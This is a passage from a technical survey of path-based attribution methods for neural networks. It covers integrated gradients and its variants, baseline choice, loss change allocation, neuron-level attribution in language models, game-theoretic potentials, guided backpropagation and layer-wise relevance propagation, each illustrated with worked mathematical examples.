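Niwarthana and colleagues ranked the variants by their shares, then removed or restored the top ones and measured the change in the prediction. Their method beat integrated gradients in both versions of this test. It outperformed all the other methods tested in the version that kept genotypes realistic, and did about as well as a Shapley method in the version that altered variants individually.

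The method does not satisfy symmetry. Suppose two variants raise the model's output by 1 only when a person has both, and each person is linked to a single nearest neighbour (k = 1). If somebody in the data has only the first variant and nobody has only the second, the path from neither to both runs through that person. The output stays at 0 while the first variant changes, so the second gets all the credit. In a study with the opposite gap, the first variant would get all the credit, even if the model were the same. The shares of credit therefore depend on who took part in the study. The segments between people also still contain unobserved points, and those segments are long in a sparse dataset.

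### Separating the path from the division of credit

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of path from the choice of how to divide the credit along it. For the division, they assume completeness, linearity and a version of the dummy axiom. They also assume that feature i's share depends only on its own contributions along the path, ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t), and not on how fast the path is travelled. They prove that the share must then be the usual integral of those contributions.

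The main idea is to find a second function in which feature i makes the same contributions and the other features make none. Such a function exists for suitable paths that do not cross themselves. In that function, feature i must receive the whole total, which is the integral of its contributions. Since feature i makes the same contributions in the original function, it must receive the same share there. This rules out dividing each step's change in proportion to the squared derivatives, because one feature's share would then depend on the derivatives of the others.

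For the second decision, Zhang and colleagues use optimal transport, the theory of moving one probability distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, which here means with the lowest average squared speed. The motion starts from a simple distribution, such as random noise, and ends at the distribution of real images. A generative network called Rectified Flow learns to approximate this motion. To explain an image, they run the flow backwards from the image to a starting point and integrate the gradient along that route.

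In the ideal case every point moves in a straight line, so the method is integrated gradients with a baseline matched to each image. Optimal transport then determines only the baseline. The images along the path may be unrealistic, since they come from distributions between noise and data. In experiments, an extra training stage called Reflow made the attributions more consistent between random seeds. In tests that deleted the highest-scoring pixels, the method was competitive with other path methods but not clearly better.

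Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep the path independent of the model being explained. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) instead defines distance using the model's derivatives and follows the shortest paths under that definition. It reports more faithful attributions than integrated gradients on its benchmarks.

Guided integrated gradients, an earlier method, also takes its path from the model. According to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), it first changes the features with the smallest gradients, to avoid regions where the gradient is erratic. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as following the steepest derivative, but they correctly note that such a path can break symmetry. It can also break linearity, because F, G and F + G may each have a different path.

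### From coarse to fine

Some methods reveal an image gradually, starting with its broad structure. Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy and sharpens it. Kim and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between input and baseline, treated as a grid of numbers, as a sum of simple patterns:

x − b = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and the sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … put the strongest patterns first. In photographs these tend to be large shapes, while the weak patterns are mostly texture and noise. If α is the progress along the path from 0 to 1, pattern i starts to appear at

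sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω. Kim and colleagues use ω = 0.4. The strongest pattern then grows between α = 0 and 0.4, a pattern half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest between about 0.6 and 1. With ω = 1, all the patterns grow together and the path is the straight line.

For any number of patterns, adding them in this order approximates the full difference as closely as possible. Kim and colleagues report cleaner heatmaps and better scores than earlier path methods on several image datasets. They point out that an optimal order of patterns does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

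They say that the method keeps all the axioms of integrated gradients, but the symmetry they prove is weaker than the symmetry axiom. They prove that if rotating the whole image by 90 degrees or reflecting it never changes the model's output, the heatmap rotates or reflects with the image. The symmetry axiom applies to any two interchangeable features. Take a two-by-two image whose pixels are 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, with a black baseline and a model that multiplies the two top pixels. The top pixels have equal values and equal roles, so the axiom requires that each get a share of 1/2.

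The strongest pattern alone sets the two pixels to about 1.17 and 0.72, because the pixels below them differ. Adding the second pattern brings both to 1. Integrating the gradient along this path gives shares of about 0.28 and 0.72. The first pixel overshoots its final value, so the path isn't monotone and the theorems about monotone paths don't cover it.

### Paths through probability distributions

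A path can also run through probability distributions over inputs instead of single inputs. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, integrate the gradient of the model's average output along such a path. For an image, each pixel value has a bell-shaped distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The path starts at μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1 on a normalised brightness scale, and ends with μᵢ at the pixel's actual value and σᵢ at 0.25. Each pixel's share is the sum of one part from the change in its mean and another from the change in its standard deviation. The standard setting uses 50 steps, with 10 randomly sampled images at each.

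They designed the method to reduce what they call shadows. In one test, they explained the output of a two-feature function at (1,1) while moving a bump in the function around a circle centred on the origin. The bump was always far from (1,1), but integrated gradients changed substantially when it crossed the straight line from the baseline to (1,1). The effect was weaker for the distributional path, because its early distributions average over a wide area. On 1,000 ImageNet images and two networks, the method came first or second on every measure they reported, with its largest lead on measures that use the sign of the attributions.

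The shares still add up, but to the change in the average output rather than the difference between the outputs at the baseline and the input. For F(x) = x², with input 1, the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1. The average of x² under a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is μ² + σ², and along the distributional path it rises only from 1 to 1.0625. The changing mean contributes 1 and the shrinking uncertainty contributes −0.9375, so the feature's share is 0.0625. The method also assumes that pixels vary independently, which makes many of its random images unrealistic.

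### Causal paths

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem in genetics. A protein called a transcription factor can control how active a gene is. If a model uses only the gene's activity, integrated gradients assigns the transcription factor zero attribution, even though it may be why the gene is active.

Their method requires a causal graph, which states which features influence which others. A second model predicts each feature from its direct causes, and the rest of that feature's change counts as its own. If cⱼ is the predicted part of feature j and hᵢ is the unexplained part of feature i, then feature i's score is

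Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) hᵢ′(t) dt + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xⱼ)(∂cⱼ/∂xᵢ) γᵢ′(t) dt

where the sum runs over the features that i directly influences. The first term is the direct effect, and the second is the indirect effect. Suppose that F = x₂, that both features rise from 0 to 1, and that each unit of x₁ raises x₂ by 0.8. Integrated gradients gives shares of 0 and 1. The causal method gives x₁ an indirect effect of 0.8 and leaves x₂ with 0.2.

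This breaks the dummy axiom, since F does not depend on x₁. Michiels and colleagues accept this. Their calculation still moves the features along the straight line from baseline to input, although they describe the method as routing the path along the causal graph. The method changes only which features are credited for each feature's movement, so its scores are not path attributions in the usual sense. Completeness still holds because every part of every movement is credited to exactly one feature.

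By default, credit moves only one link up the graph. If x₁ influences x₂, which influences x₃, and the model uses only x₃, then x₂ receives credit for its whole effect on x₃, including the part that came from x₁. Michiels and colleagues extend the method to longer chains.

On synthetic data, the method's rankings matched the true causal effects about as well as causal Shapley values did, and took minutes instead of hours to compute. On simulated gene data, the method was the best at finding the transcription factors that drove the simulation. On real cells treated with interferon-β, an immune signal, it ranked the relevant transcription factors higher than integrated gradients did.

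These tests measure how well the scores describe causes in the cell, which is what a biologist wants to know. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature, such as an applicant's gender, may instead want scores that describe the model itself. If gender influences one of the model's inputs, the causal method can give gender credit even when gender is not an input.

### Choosing a baseline

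The choice of baseline is the same kind of assumption as the choice of path. For x₁x₂ at (1,1), moving the baseline from (0,0) to (1,0) gives the same shares as keeping it at (0,0) and changing x₁ first, because the output stays at 0 while x₁ changes. Unlike a new path between the same endpoints, a new baseline can also change the total.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) regards an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear what question the attribution answers. With the average state of the atmosphere as the baseline, for example, the attribution explains why the model's output today differs from its output for average conditions. But the average of many states may never occur, and even when both endpoints are physically possible, the straight line between them may pass through states that are not.

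For images, every simple baseline favours some pixels over others. With a black baseline, a black pixel does not change along the path, so its share is always zero, even if it belongs to the object. *Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2025) shows heatmaps that miss the dark hull of a boat and the dark top of a boot for this reason. They also found that blurred baselines work badly for blurred images, and that noisy baselines give neighbouring pixels on the same object very different scores.

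They instead compute a baseline for each image. They first change the network's parameters slightly in the direction that most increases its error on the image, so that it partly "unlearns" the image. They then look for a nearby image on which the original network gives the same output as the altered network gives on the original image. That nearby image is the baseline, and the path from it to the original image is a straight line.

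Choi and colleagues argue that a network's confidence should rise steadily along a good path. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means that confidence always rises. On ResNet-18, their paths averaged 0.97, compared with 0.69 for integrated gradients with its usual baseline. On EfficientNet, the averages were 0.95 and 0.28. This result follows partly from how they choose the baseline, which must be close to the image and have lower confidence. Someone still has to choose how far to unlearn and how far the baseline may be from the image, although they say that their method removes every assumption except the model's own biases.

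### Loss change allocation

Training provides a path that a network really did follow. Its parameters, θ, start at random values and change at every step, and the training loss L(θ) measures the network's error on the training data. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divide the fall in this loss among the parameters, a method they call loss change allocation. In the step from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, parameter i's share is

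Aₜ,ᵢ = (θₜ₊₁,ᵢ − θₜ,ᵢ) × (average of ∂L/∂θᵢ between θₜ and θₜ₊₁)

This is integrated gradients applied to the loss, with the previous parameters as the baseline. A parameter with a negative share helped reduce the loss in that step, and one with a positive share helped increase it.

The average gradient has to be accurate because the loss is strongly curved. When Lan and colleagues used only the gradient at the start of each step, the estimated fall in loss for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 was wrong by about 1,190%. They reduced the error to about 0.03% by averaging the gradients at the start, middle and end with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and dividing a step further if the error was still too large.

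In that network, only 50.7% of the parameters with non-zero shares helped in an average step. Across all the networks tested, the figure was between 50% and 58%. The ResNet's first and last layers hurt overall in each of ten training runs, while all the other layers helped.

Lan and colleagues write that "any path" between the initial and final parameters may be used, because the gradient of the loss is a conservative field. This is true of the total change in loss but not of each parameter's share. Consider a network that multiplies its input by θ₁ and then by θ₂. If the input and the correct output are both 1, the loss is

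L = (1 − θ₁θ₂)²

Suppose training moves both parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, from 0 to 1, and the loss falls from 1 to 0. If one parameter changes first, the loss stays at 1 until the other changes, so the second parameter is credited with the whole fall. If they change together, each is credited with half. The mixed partial derivatives of the loss are rarely zero in a neural network, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input.

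The findings about helpful and harmful layers are therefore specific to the route that training took. A straight line from the initial to the final parameters could give every layer a different share. Lan and colleagues use the actual route, which is the natural choice for explaining what happened during training. Treating each step as a straight segment is still a small convention, since the parameters jump from one value to the next.

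The path taken in training also explains why a parameter's movement can raise the loss. If training always moved in tiny steps directly down the gradient of the full loss, parameter i would change at the rate −∂L/∂θᵢ, and its share of the change in loss would accumulate at the rate −(∂L/∂θᵢ)², which is never positive. Real training instead estimates the gradient from small batches of data, takes steps of finite size, and often uses rules such as momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps.

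Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer increased the loss because it lagged behind the other layers. As they lowered its momentum, so that its updates relied on more recent gradients, its contribution moved almost linearly from increasing the loss to reducing it. Neighbouring layers began to increase the loss instead.

They also froze layers at their initial values. Freezing the last layer improved training. Freezing the first layer stopped it from hurting, but training was no better overall because the other layers then helped less. The first layer's positive share correctly described its part in the original run, but it did not predict the effect of freezing that layer.

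### Attribution to hidden neurons

Researchers also use path integrals to find out which neurons inside a language model produce an answer. The input then follows one path and the hidden neurons follow another, and there are several ways to choose the second. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compare three:

- Conductance moves the input along a straight line and lets the neurons follow wherever the network takes them. It multiplies each small change in a neuron by the gradient at that point.
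- IG-inputs moves the input in the same way, but multiplies a neuron's average gradient by its overall change.
- IG-activations moves the neuron's own value in a straight line.

A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, two hidden neurons compute y₁ = x and y₂ = x², and the output is y₁y₂.

| Method | Share of y₁ | Share of y₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
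| IG-inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, both neurons moving together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| IG-activations, each neuron moving alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The output rises by 1. IG-inputs misses part of this rise because it does not account for y₂ changing fastest near the end, where its gradient is largest. Arora and colleagues call its path integral misspecified, although it is a reasonable approximation if the neurons change at a steady rate. In the last row, each neuron moves while the other keeps its final value. The two movements do not form one continuous path, so the gradient theorem does not apply to their sum.

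Arora and colleagues prefer RelP, which simplifies the network before taking gradients. For a given input, it holds constant the attention pattern (how much each word draws on the others), the divisors that normalise the activations, and part of the activation function. Most of the network is then linear, except the gated layers, which multiply two signals together. Multiplying the input of a gated layer by its gradient gives twice the layer's output, so RelP divides the gradient by 2.

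This "half rule" restores completeness, and for such a layer it gives exactly the same shares as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. The gradient of a product of two linear signals grows in proportion to the distance from zero, so its average along the straight line from zero is half its final value. RelP therefore depends on a choice of path in these layers, even though it does no integration.

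One test of RelP used the language model Llama 3.1 8B and sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. RelP did better than IG-activations in almost all settings and needed one backward pass through the network instead of ten. On a separate benchmark that compares small circuits with the whole model, RelP averaged 0.08, IG-inputs 0.10 and IG-activations 0.16 (lower is better). A plain gradient method also averaged 0.08, so integrating along a path brought no advantage there.

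### Freezing the nonlinear parts

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make the direct effects inside a language model fully linear. They train a replacement for the model's MLP layers, which process each word position separately. The replacement is made of features that are each active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For one prompt at a time, they freeze the attention patterns and normalising divisors at the values the original model computed. They also add correction terms so that the modified model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

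The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is then

Aₛ→ₜ = aₛ wₛ→ₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛ→ₜ is a fixed weight. The target's input, before its activation threshold, is the sum of these effects. This sum is an additive function of the source activations, so each source's share is the same for every path from zero to its actual activation. No baseline-to-input route has to be chosen, and one backward pass gives the weights.

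The result covers only direct effects. A feature passes its signal on only if its input exceeds the threshold. An effect that passes through several features is therefore not linear, and its shares can again depend on the path.

However, the attributions describe a modified model. Without the freezing and the corrections, the best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The corrections make the outputs match on the chosen prompt, but the modified model may reach them by different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed individual features in the original model and compared the effects with their graphs. The two mostly agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

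Freezing attention also leaves out why the model attended to one word rather than another. In one example, the model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after seeing its first letter, N. In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" have clear roles, but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing the attention pattern, which their method cannot show.

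In the product example, suppose that a word contributes av to the output, where a is the attention it receives and v is the information it carries, and that both rise from 0 to 1. Freezing a at 1 leaves the linear function v, so v gets all the credit on every path. In the original model, v gets all the credit only on some paths, such as the one where a changes first. Freezing the attention therefore divides the credit in the same way as choosing that path.

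## Which attribution scores are the gradient of something

The scores that a method gives at every input form a vector field, which may or may not have a potential. For smooth fields, the mixed-partial test determines whether a potential exists. In a ReLU network, a field can pass this test on every linear piece and still have no potential because of how it changes across the kinks, so it is safer to test the circulation around a loop.

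### Plain and blurred gradients

The plain gradient has F as its potential. SmoothGrad, a method for making saliency maps less noisy, has one too. It adds random noise to the input N times and averages the gradients:

SG(x) = (1/N) Σₖ ∇F(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a list of normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that as N grows, this average approaches the gradient of a blurred network, whose output at x is an average of F around x, weighted by a bell curve. The blurred network is therefore the potential for the limiting average. The paper's definition of a blurring kernel excludes the bell curve, because it requires the kernel to be zero outside a bounded region. The result still holds for Lipschitz networks, because their outputs grow too slowly for the distant tails to matter.

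For a single ReLU, max(0, x), SmoothGrad returns the proportion of noisy copies that are above 0. This is 1/2 at x = 0 and rises smoothly towards 1 as x grows. But averaging over noisy copies does little about saturation. In the saturated network 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.5 puts only 2.3% of the copies below 1, where the slope is 1, so the score is about 0.023, whereas the average gradient along the line from 0 to 2 is 0.5.

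With N noise samples, SmoothGrad is exactly the gradient of the average of N shifted copies of F if the software reuses the same noise vectors at every input. If it draws new noise each time, the scores contain random errors that are not the gradient of any one function, although these errors shrink as N grows.

Zhou and colleagues treat two related methods, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad, in the same way. NoiseGrad multiplies the network's parameters by random numbers close to 1 and averages the resulting gradients. FusionGrad also adds noise to the input. The average of the gradients of several networks is the gradient of their average output, so both methods have potentials.

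Taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did for their saliency maps, generally destroys the potential. Suppose the partial derivatives keep the signs sᵢ and sⱼ (each 1 or −1) over some region. The two sides of the test then differ by

(sᵢ − sⱼ) ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

This is zero if the signs agree or the features do not interact. For F = x₁x₂, the absolute gradient is (|x₂|, |x₁|). The signs differ where x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, and the circulation around the square with corners (0,−1), (1,−1), (1,0) and (0,0) is 2. A saliency map of absolute values is therefore computed from a conservative field but is not usually conservative.

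### The average gradient has a potential

The average gradient, before integrated gradients multiplies it by the distance each feature has moved, always has a potential. With a baseline of 0, it is

P(x) = ∫₀¹ [F(tx) − F(0)]/t dt

To check this, differentiate with respect to xᵢ. The derivative of F(tx) is t ∂F/∂xᵢ(tx), and the factor t cancels the t in the denominator:

∂P/∂xᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(tx) dt

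The right-hand side is the average gradient for feature i. The quotient (F(tx) − F(0))/t stays bounded near t = 0 because F(tx) − F(0) shrinks at least in proportion to t. For another baseline b, tx becomes b + t(x − b) and F(0) becomes F(b).

The formula for ∂P/∂xᵢ also holds for ReLU networks. If F is Lipschitz with constant K, so is P, because the factor t again cancels. The formula then holds at any x for which F is differentiable at almost every point on the line from the baseline to x.

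The saturated network shows how P differs from F. For x between 0 and 1, both equal x. Beyond 1, F stays at 1 but P continues to rise as 1 + log x (the natural logarithm). The slope of P at x = 2 is 1/2, the average gradient found earlier. Because the average gradient is the slope of P, it stays above zero after F saturates.

If F is homogeneous of degree k > 0, meaning that F(tx) = tᵏF(x) for positive t, then P = F/k, because F(0) = 0 and the integral of tᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/k. For example, F = x₁x₂² has degree 3, so P = x₁x₂²/3. Its gradient is (x₂²/3, 2x₁x₂/3), which equals (1/3, 2/3) at (1,1), the same values as in the straight-line calculation.

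The line integral of the average gradient from the baseline to x is P(x), which is usually different from the total. In this example P(1,1) is 1/3, while the output rises by 1. The total appears only when each component multiplies the distance its feature has moved:

x₁ ∂P/∂x₁ + … + xₙ ∂P/∂xₙ = F(x) − F(0)

This is the completeness of integrated gradients, written in terms of P.

### The same potential in game theory

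Economists found this potential, first for games with finitely many players, before anyone applied integrated gradients to networks. An old idea is to pay each player what the group would lose without them, but these payments generally don't add up to what the group earns (Hart 1990, in *Advances in Value Theory*). In the two-player game x₁x₂, for example, they add up to 2 instead of 1.

Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, therefore replace the group's earnings with another number, the game's potential, and pay each player the amount by which that number would fall without them. They require these payments to add up to the group's true earnings in every game. With the potential of the empty group set to 0, only one function satisfies this requirement, and the payments are the Shapley values. For a group N of n players, rearranging the requirement gives

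P(N) = [v(N) + Σᵢ P(N without i)]/n

In the glove game, where player 1 has the only left-hand glove, the potential is 0 for each player alone and for players 2 and 3 together, and 1/2 for player 1 with either of the others. For all three players it is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 2/3. Removing player 1 lowers the potential by 2/3, and removing either player 2 or player 3 lowers it by 1/6. These decreases are the Shapley values found earlier.

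Hart and Mas-Colell use one function for all the players, whereas Stern and Tettenhorst give each player a separate function on the cube of groups. Along each edge of the cube, where one player joins a group, Hart and Mas-Colell's function changes by that player's Shapley value in the game restricted to the enlarged group. If the players join in the order 1, 2, 3, the changes are 0, 1/2 and 1/6. In the order 2, 3, 1, they are 0, 0 and 2/3. Both orders add up to 2/3, as path independence requires.

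Casajus and Huettner (2017), in *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games*, list several conditions equivalent to having such a potential. One of them, balanced contributions, requires player i to gain as much from j's presence as j gains from i's. This is the counterpart of the mixed-partial test. In the glove game, player 2's presence raises player 1's value from 1/2 to 2/3, and player 1's presence raises player 2's from 0 to 1/6, so each gains 1/6.

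They also write the potential as an integral. Let v̄(x) be the average value of the group when each player i joins independently with probability xᵢ. The potential is then

P(N) = ∫₀¹ (−log t) × (d/dt) v̄(t, …, t) dt

Integration by parts turns this into ∫₀¹ v̄(t, …, t)/t dt, which is the potential of the average gradient of v̄, evaluated at (1, …, 1). In the glove game, v̄(t, t, t) = 2t² − t³, so the integral is ∫₀¹ (2t − t²) dt, which is again 2/3.

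Hart and Monderer (1997), in *Potentials and weighted values of nonatomic games*, extended the idea to games with so many players that no single one matters, and showed that on suitable spaces of differentiable games a unique potential generates the Aumann–Shapley value. Hart (1994), in *Value Equivalence Theorems*, gives the version closest to attribution. There are n types of player, xᵢ is the amount of type i, and the potential is the differentiable function that satisfies

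x · ∇P(x) = v(x) and P(0) = 0

The gradient of P is the Aumann–Shapley payoff to a single player of each type.

There is only one such function. To see why, let h(t) = P(tx) along the ray from 0 through x. The condition at tx gives t h′(t) = v(tx), so h′(t) = v(tx)/t. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives the formula for P, with v in place of F − F(0).

For attribution, this means two requirements are enough to single out integrated gradients with a fixed baseline. The shares must add up to the total at every input, and the shares per unit of change must be the gradient of some function. Together these requirements imply the straight-line path, although neither is stated in terms of paths. Someone may still reject the second requirement, since an explanation of one input does not obviously have to fit together with explanations of others.

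The same two requirements select the Shapley value when features can only be switched on or off, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's games. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value each fail the other's test. For x₁x₂² at (1,1), suppose features switch on one at a time and each receives its integrated-gradients score as it switches on. The scores sum to 2/3 if x₁ comes first and 1/3 if x₂ does, so integrated gradients has no potential over groups of features. The Shapley values for this function are half the output each. Dividing each by the change in its feature gives (x₂²/2, x₁x₂/2), which fails the mixed-partial test because the two derivatives are x₂ and x₂/2.

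*Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices* develops a potential for cost functions, where an Aumann–Shapley price is an amount per unit. In *Conservation of energy in value theory*, Ortmann (1998) draws many analogies with physics and proves a counterpart of the conservation of energy in classical mechanics. Ortmann also reinterprets the Shapley value, usually read as an average of marginal contributions, as a marginal contribution to a certain average. The formula for P similarly adds up outputs before differentiating.

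### Integrated gradients usually has no potential

The prices are the gradient of a potential, but multiplying each price by the town's demand gives bills that are not. For the two towns whose water costs the cube of their total demand, the potential is P = (x₁ + x₂)³/3. With demands of 3 and 1, both components of its gradient are 16, the price per unit, and the bills are 48 and 16. If either town demands slightly more, the other's price rises at a rate of 8 per unit, so the prices pass the mixed-partial test. The bills fail it, because extra demand from the smaller town raises the larger town's bill at a rate of 3 × 8 = 24, while extra demand from the larger town raises the smaller town's bill at a rate of 8.

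In general, with a baseline of 0, the integrated gradients are Aᵢ = xᵢ ∂P/∂xᵢ, and

∂Aᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂Aⱼ/∂xᵢ = (xᵢ − xⱼ) ∂²P/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

For a smooth F, this is zero throughout a box around the baseline only if every mixed partial derivative of P is zero, which makes P additive. F is then additive too, because F(x) − F(0) is the sum of the terms xᵢ ∂P/∂xᵢ. Conversely, if F is additive, each Aᵢ depends only on xᵢ, so a potential exists. Integrated gradients is therefore a conservative field over inputs exactly when F is additive, which is also the condition for each feature's share to be independent of the path.

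For x₁x₂, both scores are x₁x₂/2. The derivative of the first score with respect to x₂ is x₁/2, and the derivative of the second with respect to x₁ is x₂/2. These differ when x₁ ≠ x₂, so the scores have no potential. For x₁x₂², the scores are x₁x₂²/3 and 2x₁x₂²/3. Going counterclockwise around the square with corners (1,0), (2,0), (2,1) and (1,1), their line integrals along the four sides are 0, 4/9, −1/2 and −2/9, so the circulation is −5/18. For the average gradient, the integrals along the same sides are 0, 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which add up to zero.

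Changing how one measures displacement brings the potential back. Suppose every feature is positive, and let uᵢ = log xᵢ. A small change in xᵢ is then xᵢ times the change in uᵢ, so

∂P/∂uᵢ = xᵢ ∂P/∂xᵢ = Aᵢ

In logarithmic coordinates, integrated gradients is the gradient of P. Each score Aᵢ is the rate at which P rises per proportional change in xᵢ, so a 1% increase in xᵢ raises P by about 0.01 × Aᵢ. Completeness corresponds to increasing every feature by the same small percentage, which moves the input directly away from the baseline and raises P at a rate equal to the sum of the scores.

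Whether a list of scores has a potential therefore depends on the displacement that each score multiplies. Multiplying the average gradient by ordinary changes in the features gives the same line integral as multiplying integrated gradients by proportional changes, so the logarithmic version adds no new conservative quantity. It is also undefined when a feature equals its baseline, because the distance between them is zero and zero has no logarithm. Using the logarithm of the distance allows features below the baseline, but no path in these coordinates can cross it.

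The simpler score xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ, known as gradient × input, behaves the same way, with F in place of P. The cross-derivatives of the scores for inputs i and j differ by (xᵢ − xⱼ) ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. For positive inputs, the scores form the gradient of F with respect to the logarithms of the inputs.

### Guided backpropagation

Some methods change the rules of backpropagation, usually to produce cleaner heatmaps. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal to be positive, and otherwise replaces it with 0.

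A network with two inputs shows that the result need not be the gradient of anything:

F(x, y) = max(0, max(0, x) − max(0, y))

For positive inputs with x > y, the true gradient is (1, −1). Guided backpropagation returns (1, 0) because the signal reaching the ReLU for y is −1, and the method sets negative signals to zero. When x < y, the outer ReLU is off and both methods return (0, 0).

| Side of the square | True gradient | Guided backpropagation |
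|---|---|---|
| (1,1) to (2,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2,1) to (2,2) | −1 | 0 |
| (2,2) to (1,2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,2) to (1,1) | 0 | 0 |
| Circulation | 0 | 1 |

The loop touches the kink at x = y only at two corners, so no choice of derivative at the kink changes these numbers. Both fields are constant on each side of the kink, so they pass the mixed-partial test there. A field can have a potential across the kink only if its dot product with (1, 1), the direction of the kink, is the same on both sides. For the true gradient, this is 1 − 1 = 0 on one side and 0 on the other. For guided backpropagation, it is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so that field has no potential.

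The problem arises only with at least two layers of ReLUs. With one hidden layer, F is a sum of terms vₖ max(0, wₖ · x), and the signal passed back to hidden unit k is always vₖ. Guided backpropagation drops the units with negative vₖ, so it returns the gradient of a smaller network made only of the units with positive vₖ. That smaller network is a potential for the attributions, but it is not the function being explained. With more layers, the signals that the rule discards change with the input, so there may be no single smaller network whose gradient it returns.

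### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network as relevance. At each layer, it divides the relevance of a unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If hᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ its weight to unit j in the next layer, and Rⱼ the relevance of unit j, the basic rule is

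Rᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼhᵢ / Σₖ wₖⱼhₖ] Rⱼ

For each j, the fractions in brackets add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same at every layer. This conservation of relevance resembles water flowing through branching pipes. Like completeness, it concerns only the sum of the scores at one input.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, cite earlier proofs that, in networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. The reason is easiest to see without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Suppose the relevance of each unit j in some layer is aⱼ ∂F/∂aⱼ, where aⱼ is its activation. This is true at the output, where the derivative is 1. An active unit's activation equals its weighted sum, so aⱼ cancels the denominator in the rule, leaving

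Rᵢ = hᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ∂F/∂aⱼ = hᵢ ∂F/∂hᵢ

where the sum covers the active units. The same form thus passes down layer by layer to the input.

Euler's theorem explains why the scores add up to the output. Doubling the input of a bias-free ReLU network doubles every activation, and in general F(tx) = tF(x) for positive t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives

x₁ ∂F/∂x₁ + … + xₙ ∂F/∂xₙ = F(x)

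Such a network is homogeneous of degree 1, so P = F and the average gradient along the straight line from a zero baseline to the input equals the gradient at the input. Integrated gradients, gradient × input and the basic LRP rule therefore give the same scores. Hart uses the same step for markets in which doubling the number of players doubles the earnings.

Even in this favourable case, relevance can be conserved without the scores being the gradient of a potential. An example is F(x, y) = max(0, x − 2y) on the rectangle with corners (2,1), (4,1), (4,2) and (2,2). The output is positive on the bottom and right sides, except at (2,1) and (4,2), which lie on the kink, and it is zero on the other two sides. The table also includes a popular variant of LRP that passes relevance only to positive contributions.

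| Method | Scores where x > 2y | Sum of scores | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −2) | −1 | 0 |
| Basic LRP rule | (x, −2y) | x − 2y | 3 |
| Positive-only LRP rule | (x − 2y, 0) | x − 2y | 2 |

Both LRP rules give scores that sum exactly to the output, but neither rule has a potential. The gradient does have a potential, though the sum of its components is unrelated to the output. The positive-only rule lacks a potential even within the linear piece, because the score of x changes with y while the score of y stays at 0.

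When a ReLU network has biases, the input scores x ∂F/∂x may not sum to the output. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) uses a decomposition from earlier work that also gives each bias b a score, b ∂F/∂b. Doubling the input and all the biases together doubles the network's output, so by Euler's theorem the input and bias scores together sum to the output. In the saturated network 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, the scores correctly sum to 1, but the constant added at the output receives the full score of 1, while the input and the bias inside the ReLU both receive 0.

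Grabska-Barwińska tested how much biases matter in more than 20 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Setting the biases to zero severely reduced the performance of most of the modern ones, all of which used batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations and adds a learned offset. Retraining restored performance, with a bias-free ResNet-50 recovering more than 99% of the original. For a picture of a gazelle, this network's scores summed to 20.2 at every layer. In the original network, the sums differed greatly from the output of 18.3 and were negative at many layers.

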